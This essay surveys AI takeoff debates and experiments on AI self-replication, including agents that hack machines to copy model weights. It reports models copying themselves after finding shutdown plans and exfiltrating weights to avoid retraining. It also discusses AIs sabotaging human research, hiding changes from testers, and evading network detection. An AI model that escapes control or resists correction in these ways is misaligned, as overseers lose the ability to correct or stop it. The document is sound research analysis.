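Engelbart's experience shows that a promising feedback loop can be too weak to matter, but it is poor evidence about a loop that includes the mind itself. The disagreement depends largely on whether intelligence has what Hanson calls "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. The lumpier intelligence is, the further one project could pull ahead of the rest.

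### Effort divided by resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a formula that fits both positions in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Hanson's thousands of small insights amount to high recalcitrance, while Yudkowsky's loop makes optimisation power grow. The crossover is Bostrom's term for the point after which the system supplies most of the optimisation power. From then on, each improvement adds substantially to the effort behind the next one.

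Bostrom's quantities have no agreed units, but an invented example shows how the formula works. Let *I* be the system's ability, with 1 for human level and 10 for superhuman. People contribute 1 unit of effort and the system contributes *I* units, so the crossover comes at human level. If *R* is the resistance,

d*I*/d*t* = (1 + *I*) ÷ *R*

Suppose *R* is 1 at human level, meaning one unit of effort raises *I* by 1 in a year. The interval is the time *I* takes to go from 1 to 10.

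| As ability rises, resistance | Length of the interval |
|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (*R* = 1/*I*) | 7 months |
| Stays the same (*R* = 1) | 20 months |
| Rises in proportion (*R* = *I*) | 7 years |
| Rises with the square (*R* = *I*²) | 42 years |

All four rows have the same starting point and rule for effort. The system improves itself in each of them, so self-improvement alone does not determine whether the interval is short. If resistance stayed the same, people would need nine years without the system's help.

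The example assumes that the first human-level AI contributes as much as everyone else working on it, but a single copy would not. If 10,000 people were doing the research, one copy would add only a ten-thousandth of their effort, and the crossover would require about 10,000 copies. Copying could therefore shorten the interval. The owners of Patel's million engineers could assign them to AI research, and if the copies' efforts added up as people's do, the crossover would come as soon as there was hardware to run enough of them.

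### A new kind of AI in a basement

Under Bostrom's formula, the interval could also be short without self-improvement if resistance is low. In the example above, people working without the AI's help would need about eleven months if resistance stayed at a tenth of its original level. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argues for a similar view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025).

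Byrnes believes that language models will never become superhuman AI. He expects superhuman AI to come from an undiscovered kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm spread across 100 million repeating units. He adds that the design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and that not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet this one design, without modification, was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, which in Hanson's terms means that intelligence is very lumpy.

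He expects the new AI to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed. The training would take less than a thousandth of the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4. In practice, he expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

He also thinks that very little research would separate an unimpressive version from a superhuman one, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. His upper estimate for how long this would take is two years, enough time for fifteen people to do 30 person-years of work. His lower estimate is zero, because a single training run might take the system to superhuman level. He says that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

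Byrnes expects so little work because a brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Language models instead imitate human text, which makes them useful quickly but gives them no clear way past existing human knowledge. Most of the work on a brain-like AI would go into reaching the level of a skilled human, and the same method could then continue well beyond it. Until then, language models could already do everything the system could, so hardly anyone would notice it.

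In Byrnes's account, AI becomes superhuman partly through copying and merging. Once developers have an algorithm as good as a human brain, they can give it more neurons, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies have learned into one set of weights. He pictures the result as a million fast, telepathic, scaled-up clones of the mathematician John von Neumann. Because he counts this population as superhuman, *C*, *J* and *S* would almost coincide. Karnofsky describes an even larger population of copies but treats them as human-level AI, so part of the disagreement is about whether to judge one copy or all of them together.

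Byrnes gives self-modification a smaller role than Yudkowsky does. He thinks an AI good enough at research to improve itself would already have the general competence that makes it dangerous, and that recursive self-improvement would only shorten an already short period.

Byrnes doubts that developers would use the new AI much before it was superhuman. They would need little money, so they would have little reason to stop and sell an early version instead of improving it. A group with a large lead and good secrecy could choose to go slowly, but he expects this to add months at best.

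### Slightly worse systems come first

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gave the best-known argument against such sudden jumps in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse, and that one will already be changing the world. Similarly, AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it. He expects world output to double over some four-year period, growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. That would be very fast by historical standards, but people would see it happening.

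The same argument applies to copying. As Byrnes states the objection, before their AI reached human level, developers could use speed, scale and cloning to make up for what it lacked. Large numbers of slightly weaker copies would then be working before the interval began.

Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck kept an already impressive AI from becoming superhuman, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't see what the bottleneck would be. If researchers did get stuck, he thinks they could find the missing details in about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would be much easier to use once someone understood the brain's general method. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but he notes that wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin could have been invented much earlier.

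Readers of the essay suggested possible bottlenecks. One was efficiency. An early version of the algorithm might need 1,000 times the computing power a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. It would then work first on a large cluster, where it could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming card. Another was that the brain might combine about twenty innovations, each hard to discover. Because evolution proceeds by small steps, each innovation should have been useful when it appeared, so an AI with only some of them should be partly intelligent.

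A third reader pointed out that researchers might rediscover the innovations in a different order. Engineers developed the modern steam engine from cruder engines that worked, but a modern one copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place. Byrnes replied that a partial version would still be worse than language models, so the new AI would seem impressive only when it was nearly finished.

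Game-playing programs provide some evidence for both sides. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to somewhat better than the best. But the reader who raised efficiency noted that chess and Go programs overall took many years to pass through the human range. This reader estimated that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play, a rise of about 5.5 standard deviations in human terms, would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

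For AI in general, the same reader expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power around the level of the best humans. At that rate, a rise of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power. No company could enlarge its biggest cluster that much within a few years, although it could easily find 40,000 times the power of one gaming card. Byrnes's short interval therefore depends on his estimate of the computing power needed, which is one of his least certain claims because nobody has built the algorithm.

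### What language models have changed

Language models have developed more as Christiano expected than as Yudkowsky did. Weaker models came first and were already useful, and they came from a large industry with huge data centres. Byrnes himself says their progress took prodigious amounts of computing power and research, which also fits Hanson's picture. Byrnes acknowledged in 2025 that they were already within the human range in many respects, so that range has proved wide enough for AI to spend years in it.

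Some of Yudkowsky's premises now look stronger. A single training method has produced ability in many subjects without programmers writing in each piece of knowledge. The hardware overhang is also real. But neither has yet led to a jump from unimpressive to superhuman ability.

Byrnes thinks this history is weak evidence about brain-like AI, because language models learn so differently. Developers now give language models a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes estimates that even if this took half of the computing power used in training, it might supply only about 0.01% of the information the model learns.

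Byrnes illustrates the point with made-up numbers. In his example, an untrained model has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of completing a task. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, a gain of about 322 bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, a gain of only about 10 bits. But a model that succeeds 90% of the time is far more useful than one that almost always fails, and Byrnes agrees that the last step matters a lot in practice. The calculation is better evidence of where most of the learning comes from than of how far the method can go.

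Byrnes also discusses recent mathematical results from language models, including one on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He argues that mathematicians can understand these results with concepts they already have. AlphaZero, by contrast, overtook centuries of human chess and Go knowledge in 72-hour training runs. Another commenter objected that Go has properties that many other fields lack, so AlphaZero may be a poor guide to how fast AI would progress elsewhere.

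He still believes that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will, but admits he finds it hard to turn this into concrete predictions. He is confident that language models won't develop science centuries beyond ours and colonise the galaxy, but less sure that they couldn't wipe out humanity. In 2025 he expected them to remain productivity aids, like search engines and code editors, rather than become autonomous researchers. That forecast looks much weaker now that language models have settled open problems in mathematics.

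Byrnes estimated in 2025 that brain-like AI would probably take 5 to 25 years to arrive. Even if he is right about brain-like AI, language models could do a great deal in that time, and could run as millions of copies. Byrnes would not call them human-level, because his standard includes founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He thinks that even if he were wrong and moderately capable general AI spread across the world's chips for five years, the first superhuman AI could still outbid or crush all of it. In that case there would be an interval, but whatever the earlier AI systems had built or agreed among themselves might not survive the arrival of superhuman AI.

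## The view that human-level AI would gain little from these abilities

A long interval would matter less if human-level AI could do little with it. James Miller, an economist who wrote the book *Singularity Rising*, gave Gizmodo four reasons why the first human-equivalent AI might not modify itself:

- Its source code might make it not want to.
- It might need so much hardware that, for a short time, it could not get any more.
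- It might be an emulation, and find itself as hard to change as Miller finds his son's copy of the game *Minecraft*.
- It would protect its ultimate goals, because an AI that changed them would be less likely to achieve them.

Miller expects AI to become superintelligent shortly after it reaches human level, so he offers these as possible exceptions. Other writers have developed some of them into serious arguments.

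Writing reluctance into source code made sense when people expected programmers to write an AI's motives by hand. A language model's motives, if that is the right word, come mostly from training, so a developer would have to train the reluctance in and check that it lasted. Developers also have good reason to want a willing model. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures how much OpenAI's own researchers use AI agents that write code. These agents act on request and do not modify themselves on their own initiative. But the researchers' job is to build AI, and a model that refused to work on its successors would be much less useful to them.

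Nobody has built an emulation, but Miller's comparison with *Minecraft* also applies to neural networks, which people copy without fully understanding. Miller adds that it should at least be possible to speed up such a mind.

### A mind that cannot read itself

Sotala reports a more general version of this problem, which he credits to the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. In some systems, the behaviour of the whole is very hard to derive from the rules its parts follow. For example, someone who knew exactly how each driver brakes and accelerates might still have to run a simulation to find out where traffic jams would form. If intelligence is like this, nobody can work out which change would make a mind more intelligent just by studying its parts.

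A human-level AI would have no advantage here over the people who made it, because by definition it is only about as good at interpreting weights as a skilled person. When it tried to modify itself, it would be doing ordinary AI research with itself as the subject. That could still speed up progress, but only in the way that hiring more researchers does.

Miller's own answer is that the AI could improve without such understanding by slightly changing each of many copies, keeping the best one and repeating. This resembles Shulman's experiments on copies. Sotala likewise thinks opacity would slow self-improvement but not stop it, because a mind could still explore related designs systematically.

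How well this blind search works depends on what the AI changes. Suppose it makes a small random change to all *n* weights of a model. Most of the change will be in useless directions, and the effect on performance, good or bad, will typically be about 1/√*n* of the gain from a training step of the same size. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, so √*n* is about 1.7 million. Keeping the best of a million randomly changed copies would make the gain about five times larger, but still only about three millionths of the gain from one ordinary training step. Nobody would improve weights this way when training is available, and training doesn't require anyone to understand the weights either.

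Blind search is more promising for choices that training cannot easily make, such as the arrangement of layers, the mix of training examples or the scaffolding. There are far fewer of these choices, and human researchers already settle many of them by trial and error. But each trial takes time and hardware, and a new arrangement of layers usually needs at least a small training run. Sotala also warns that a change may cause problems that appear only later, so each copy would need testing for a long time. If the tests took a month, even a million copies tested side by side would produce only one new generation a month.

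AI systems may not remain opaque. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AI might become clever enough to understand and edit its own weights, or might design a much more comprehensible AI that could understand itself. This is plausible for AI in general, but an AI that could do what no human researcher can might already be well above human level in AI research, the field that matters most here. The suggestion therefore gives little reason to think the first human-level AI could do either.

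### A successor with other goals

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, develops the point about protecting goals into a full argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He starts from the usual reasons for people to fear very capable AI. A very capable system could have any goal, and almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. It is also hard to make sure that a system has the intended goals (the alignment problem). Salib argues that these reasons apply just as much to an AI thinking of creating, or becoming, a more capable one. When he applies words like "fear" to an AI, he means only that it would act as if it were afraid.

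In his example, an AI that makes paper clips trains a more capable successor with a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scores performance during training. If the formula gives each system credit only for the clips it makes, the two will compete for metal. The AI could avoid this by having both systems share a single score, or by retraining itself instead of building a successor.

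But training can instil a goal that only correlates with a high score. The original AI may have learned to value bending metal because that was how it made clips. Its successor may find that casting them is more efficient and learn to value casting. The successor is an improvement according to the formula, but an AI that values bending would see it as a dangerous failure. Salib gives a real example in which researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. In a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless.

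The AI could protect itself by writing its learned goals directly into its successor, if it could find them. Those goals are spread across billions of weights that nobody can interpret, which makes self-improvement risky as well as slow.

Salib argues that an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this risk, improving AI, and aligning the improved version. He expects them to come in that order, because most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably have solved it by now. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

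When Salib first posted the paper in May 2023, GPT-4 could explain the risk but did not seem very good at AI research. Models have since become much more useful for research, while alignment remains unsolved, so the order has held so far. Signs of the levelling off are harder to see.

People could also keep improving AI whether or not the AI wanted them to. Salib accepts this, but suggests that a few capable systems might stop them by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. He expects the first system that could improve itself to have few rivals or none, which would make it easy to agree on a halt. It seems unlikely to have so few, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best models with downloadable weights were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Salib also thinks AI systems could win one another's trust by revealing their code. He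 concedes that this works only if they can understand the relevant parts, and not understanding such code is what made them afraid to improve themselves.

The threat of replacement makes his argument weaker still. Let *p* be the chance that an improved version would keep the AI's goals, *b* how many times as much it would then achieve, and *s* the chance that the AI will survive if it stays as it is. Suppose also that the AI achieves nothing if it is replaced or its goals change. If it tries to maximise what it can expect to achieve, it should improve itself when

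*p* × *b* > *s*

If an improved version would achieve five times as much, an AI certain to survive should upgrade only if it has more than a 20% chance of keeping its goals. If its owners are 90% likely to replace it, a chance of just over 2% is enough. Miller similarly argues that an AI facing competition may lose everything if it waits and another upgrades first.

Salib's reasoning also applies only to systems that consider their own goals. It would not deter an agent that helped build its successor simply because someone asked.

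### Copying, modifying and merging compared

Salib's argument is much weaker for copying, because an exact copy starts with the same weights and therefore the same learned goals. He still sees two dangers. The first is that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways their members did not intend. The second is that a goal may refer to the AI that holds it. If an AI wants to maximise the metal that it bends itself, its copy will want to maximise the metal that the copy bends, and the two will compete. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for its own actions.

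That is less clear for language models. Developers often train one set of weights on the work of many instances, so a reward for one instance's work changes the weights they all share. A model trained this way has no obvious reason to prefer one instance's success to another's. An AI that was still worried could give each copy a short task and then delete it, as in Shulman's superorganism.

Modified copies are riskier, though much depends on the modification. New instructions or scaffolding don't change the weights and are easy to undo. Further training does change the weights, and may change the AI's goals too. The AI could proceed in small steps and test each new version before trusting it. But if each step had a 1% chance of changing the goals unnoticed, there would be only about a 37% chance that they stayed the same through 100 steps. A capable copy might also realise that it was being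 tested and hide what had changed.

Merging exposes two systems to the danger at once, unless they leave their weights as they are.

| Operation | Changes the weights? | Risk to the AI's present goals |
|---|---|---|
| Making an exact copy | No | Low, unless the goals refer to one instance |
| Running on faster hardware | No | Low, though Salib thinks a much faster mind might develop new priorities |
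| Changing instructions, memory or scaffolding | No | Usually low, and easy to reverse |
| Training further | Yes | High |
| Learning from another system's outputs by distillation | Yes, in the student | High for the student |
| Joining weights with another system | Yes | High for both systems |
| Agreeing to pursue a compromise | No | A known concession, plus the risk of cheating |
| Building a joint successor | New weights | High for both systems |

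An AI that accepted Salib's argument would therefore have reason to avoid retraining and most kinds of merging, but much less reason to avoid copying. Superhuman AI would probably take longer to arrive, because human-level AI would not be trying to make itself superhuman, and copies would have more time to multiply. A sceptic needs a different argument to show that human-level AI would also gain little from copying, and the most obvious one is cost.

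### The cost of the first copies

The first system to reach a given level is usually expensive to run. This partly supports Miller's point about a hardware shortage, although he expected the shortage to be brief. His point applies less to the company that trained the AI because, by the earlier calculation, it could run a great many copies on its training machines.

The cost of running AI also falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

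The cost of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The early rate matters most for the first human-level AI. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium until competitors catch up. Suppose the first human-level AI cost $1,000 for work that a person would do for $50. It would match the person's price after about eight months at the initial rate, or fourteen months at the average rate. On these figures, expense would delay widespread copying by about a year, which would make copying unimportant only if superhuman AI arrived within that year.

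*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers with benchmark scores and found that prices adjusted for quality fell by only about 52% a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, increased the number of tokens used faster than the price of a token fell. Zhu's adjustment for quality is uncertain, since leaving out benchmarks that might have leaked into training data changes the annual rate considerably.

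Both findings could be right, because Roodman and Bye track the lowest price of a fixed level of performance, whereas many buyers have spent their savings on models that think for longer. Their measure is the better guide to what a copy of an existing AI will cost. But benchmark scores are a poor measure of whether AI can do a whole job, and nobody knows what it will cost for AI to do human-level work that it cannot yet do. In a November report included in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), six models, among them Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

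Hardware is also becoming more plentiful. Li reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents was growing 4.6-fold a year, or doubling about every five and a half months. Some of the fall in prices comes from better hardware, so multiplying this growth by the fall in prices would count the same progress twice.

Chips are still scarce because demand for tokens, by Epoch AI's estimate, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also points out that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading companies, but those chips have owners too.

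When chips are scarce, a copy has to earn more, because its work must be worth more than anything else the chip could do. A copy as able as a skilled worker might easily earn that much. Scarcity would then limit the number of copies and displace less valuable uses of the chips. The shortage would be a greater obstacle for an AI trying to copy itself without its owner's help, because it would have to outbid paying customers or take over machines already in use.

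## Whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help

To replicate itself, an AI system must obtain a machine, move its weights there, start a working copy, and keep that copy running, either by paying for the machine or by avoiding detection.

Researchers have tested mainly the first three parts. They used artificial conditions, partly because a fully realistic test would mean releasing a self-copying program on the internet.

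### Copying to a machine that was already open

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first widely discussed tests. In December 2024 it reported that AI systems had copied running instances of themselves in roughly 30 steps. Critics replied that this amounted to moving a working program to another folder on the same computer.

The group then ran a larger test, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), with a separate target machine simulated on a server. The researchers combined the same scaffolding with 32 different language models and told each system to copy itself to the target, without instructions on how to do it. An attempt succeeded only if both the model and the agent program around it were running on the target and answering requests, and the copy could keep running without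 the original.

Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The smallest successful model had 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for a model of that size to 70% for one with 123 billion weights. These rates are very rough, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and seven in ten with anything from 35% to 93%. The difference between models that never succeeded and models that usually did is more convincing than any single figure.

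None of these models was close to the best of its time, and even the strongest ranked well below OpenAI's o1 on public leaderboards. The researchers mainly used models with downloadable weights, because an agent that relied on OpenAI's servers would stop working, along with all its copies, when OpenAI switched the servers off. Only models above a certain score on LiveBench, a general test of ability, replicated at all, so the skill seems to come with general competence rather than from special training.

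The target was easy, however, because the systems already had access to it and the researchers had installed some basic software on it. The systems mostly had to move the weights and start the copy. Pan and colleagues report that some attempts still succeeded when the target had missing software, a restricted network or too little disk space. They also describe cases in which a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and then copied itself without being told to. These cases show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would.

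### Testing the parts separately

*RepliBench* is a 2025 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided self-replication into 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, getting hold of weights, replicating onto a machine, and persisting there. They tested five models, though the institute's announcement mentions seven, and concluded that none could fully replicate itself.

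According to the AI Security Institute, models consistently did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to replicate onto the machines they had obtained and to keep their access. In one of the harder tasks, an agent had to set up copies of itself across a network, and a copy was then tested to see whether it could repeat the task.

The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. That sounds close to mastery, but the score was for succeeding at least once in ten tries. If *p* is the chance of success on one try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

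1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

which reaches 50% when *p* is only about 7%. An AI that could retry freely might not mind failing 93% of the time. One that had to avoid notice would.

The institute also warned that an agent that passed every part might still fail at the whole. Errors accumulate over a long job, so an agent that completed each of five steps 80% of the time would complete all five only about a third of the time. This may be one reason the institute's conclusion was more cautious than Pan and colleagues' about a month earlier. The other is that many of its tasks involved obstacles that the Fudan targets did not have.

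### Breaking in before copying

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps of self-replication together. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports more than 1,000 runs in which an agent had to break into another machine, move a model's weights there and start a copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The agents received one instruction at the start and no human help after that.

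The researchers tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus on the same target. They left out runs in which the model refused the task.

| | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Moved the weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Got a copy to answer | 2 | 6 | 29 |

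The Opus models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. All three generations broke into this easy target almost every time, so the improvement came entirely from the later steps. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights, while Opus 4.5 moved them but seldom got the copy to work. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs.

Strictly, none of this was self-replication. Claude and GPT models run on their owners' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the files of Qwen3.5-122B, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to copy. Opus 4.6 therefore made a working copy of a different, weaker model. Air and colleagues treat these figures as an estimate of how well downloadable models will copy themselves once they are as capable as the Claude and GPT models tested.

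Some Qwen models copied themselves. Qwen3.5-122B, with 122 billion weights, succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, or 19%. It refused in another 77 runs, so its success rate over all runs was 7%. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model less than a quarter of the size, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%, on a single data-centre chip. One model with 35 billion weights never succeeded in 25 runs, but its successor of the same size succeeded in 4 of 31. Runs that failed late usually did so because the agent ran out of room for text or a file transfer took too long. Better scaffolding could probably fix both problems.

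A copy that cannot make further copies is a dead end, so Palisade also tested chains. In one version, the researchers saved a target exactly as a successful agent had left it and used the new copy to attack a second machine, then did the same again with a third. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of the runs against the second target and 6% of those against the third. If each copy had only one try, the chance of completing all three steps would be

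0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand.

In the other version, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model copied itself to the second machine, and each new copy then copied itself to the next machine, ending with the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it. One completed chain shows that a model can do this, but it is little evidence of how reliably.

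Air and colleagues list several ways their test was easier than real-world conditions. They designed each target with a single, simple weakness and none of the defences that companies normally install. The targets also held login details that real websites rarely expose. Agents knew the name of the machine to attack, whereas a self-replicating AI would have to find one that was reachable, badly protected and equipped with suitable chips. Few servers on the internet have such chips. Air and colleagues think finding them would probably be the main bottleneck, but they did not test that step.

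Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reported in August that another self-spreading agent completed a full attack about 37% of the time. This is close to Qwen3.6-27B's 33%, but the two experiments were too different for the similarity to mean much.

Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that self-replicating AI agents were an immediate threat. They said that moving hundreds of gigabytes of files around a monitored network would probably set off alarms. One of them, Watkins, said that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs so much hardware.

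The objection that someone would notice the transfer is stronger for some networks than for others. Qwen3.5-122B is about 119 gigabytes, which takes about 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit a second. That would stand out in an ordinary office. But Air and colleagues point out that the machines that can run a large model are mostly in places where people transfer large models all the time. They add that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need about ten days to detect an intruder.

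### Copies on cheap devices

If powerful chips are rare, an AI might try to spread across ordinary devices instead. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examined this possibility in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Based on three experiments, they suggest that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

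The first was about whether cheap devices could run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that no single box had enough memory for a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights, so each held a small piece. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. Epoch AI's figure for human thought, used earlier to count digital workers, is about 8 tokens a second, so this copy was about 20 times slower than a person. A job that took 100,000 tokens, the low end of what GPT-5 used on an hour-long software task, would take the 15 boxes about three days.

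In the second experiment, a model with 9 billion weights had to get a language model running on various kinds of hardware without prepared instructions, and it succeeded on 8 of 9. Ordinary malicious software usually works only on systems its programmer planned for. Zhou and Freeman think an AI replicator would be different because it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. But here again the model was not copying itself, since a Qwen model installed a model from Meta, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site.

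The third experiment combined the steps. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, cut off from the internet, and told an agent on one of them to spread to the rest. GLM-5.2, a larger downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open model to complete the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to 量子位, seven in the other. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when combining them.

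The researchers had made this test easy, too. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the imitation devices required no login, which Zhou and Freeman themselves say makes the result an upper bound. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server and installed a model with 8 billion weights on them. That smaller model could not have directed the operation itself, so switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the spread.

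Zhou and Freeman's warning therefore rests on a forecast. They roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. They also found that small models got better at setting up copies when each generation left notes for the next, with the success rate rising from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. But they acknowledge that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

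Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, was much harsher. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the agents, the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and the target machines were open to anyone. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still had not demonstrated what the headline claimed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in capability.

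Kurtzer is right that nothing in the experiment copied itself. His point about instructions matters less, because someone who wanted to release such a program would also give it instructions. How much it matters that the test machines were open depends on the device. Many household devices are evidently not much better protected than those machines. 量子位 describes a real botnet, Kimwolf, that infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap television boxes and routers, without any help from a language model.

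Even a botnet of that size would not give an AI much computing power. Two million devices in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies. Zhou and Freeman estimate, according to 量子位, that these would produce as many tokens as about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 such chips for running its models in late 2025, or 12,000 times as many. An AI spread across devices this way would be hard to remove because it would have no central point to shut off, but it would be a very weak competitor to anyone with a data centre.

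The devices also limit how capable each copy can be. After reading about the experiment, Adrian Saxton, who writes about AI security, put a model with one billion weights on the small computer that controls the lights at home. That computer has 4 gigabytes of memory, the same as one of Anthropic's television boxes. The model had permission to control three devices, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not one of them and did not exist (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). Models that fit easily on one cheap device are still a long way from being able to plan their own spread. More capable models have to be split across many devices, which makes them slow and dependent on every device staying connected.

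### Ability and inclination

In all of the main experiments, people told the systems to replicate. The results are therefore evidence of ability, not of inclination.

Air and colleagues also summarise other researchers' findings on whether AI systems are inclined to copy themselves. The AI Security Institute found that the ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% in the models it tested between 2023 and 2025, but saw no spontaneous attempts. Other researchers have set up situations that provoked attempts. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus had learned from documents that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given a chance to copy its weights elsewhere, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In another experiment, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when given control of a group of machines and put under pressure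 in their work.

These attempts suggest that models can treat copying as a means to another goal, but none of the results shows a lasting drive to multiply. Air and colleagues agree that current systems may not have such a drive, but expect that training on longer and more independent tasks could produce it, because an agent that survives longer gets more done.

Whether an AI is inclined to copy itself hardly matters if people release it as a worm on purpose. Watkins regarded human attackers as the more immediate worry. Every model that copied itself in Palisade's experiments is free to download, and so is the scaffolding.

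### How good the evidence is

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues published a more systematic review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. For each study, three of the researchers independently judged whether it measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

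The review rated autonomous replication "Speculative", its lowest grade. Only two of the studies dealt with it, one giving weak evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously and the other giving weak evidence that they cannot. The review's rules count such a tie as unresolved. The split resembles the disagreement between Pan and colleagues, who announced that replication had already happened, and the AI Security Institute, which concluded that no model could yet carry out the whole process.

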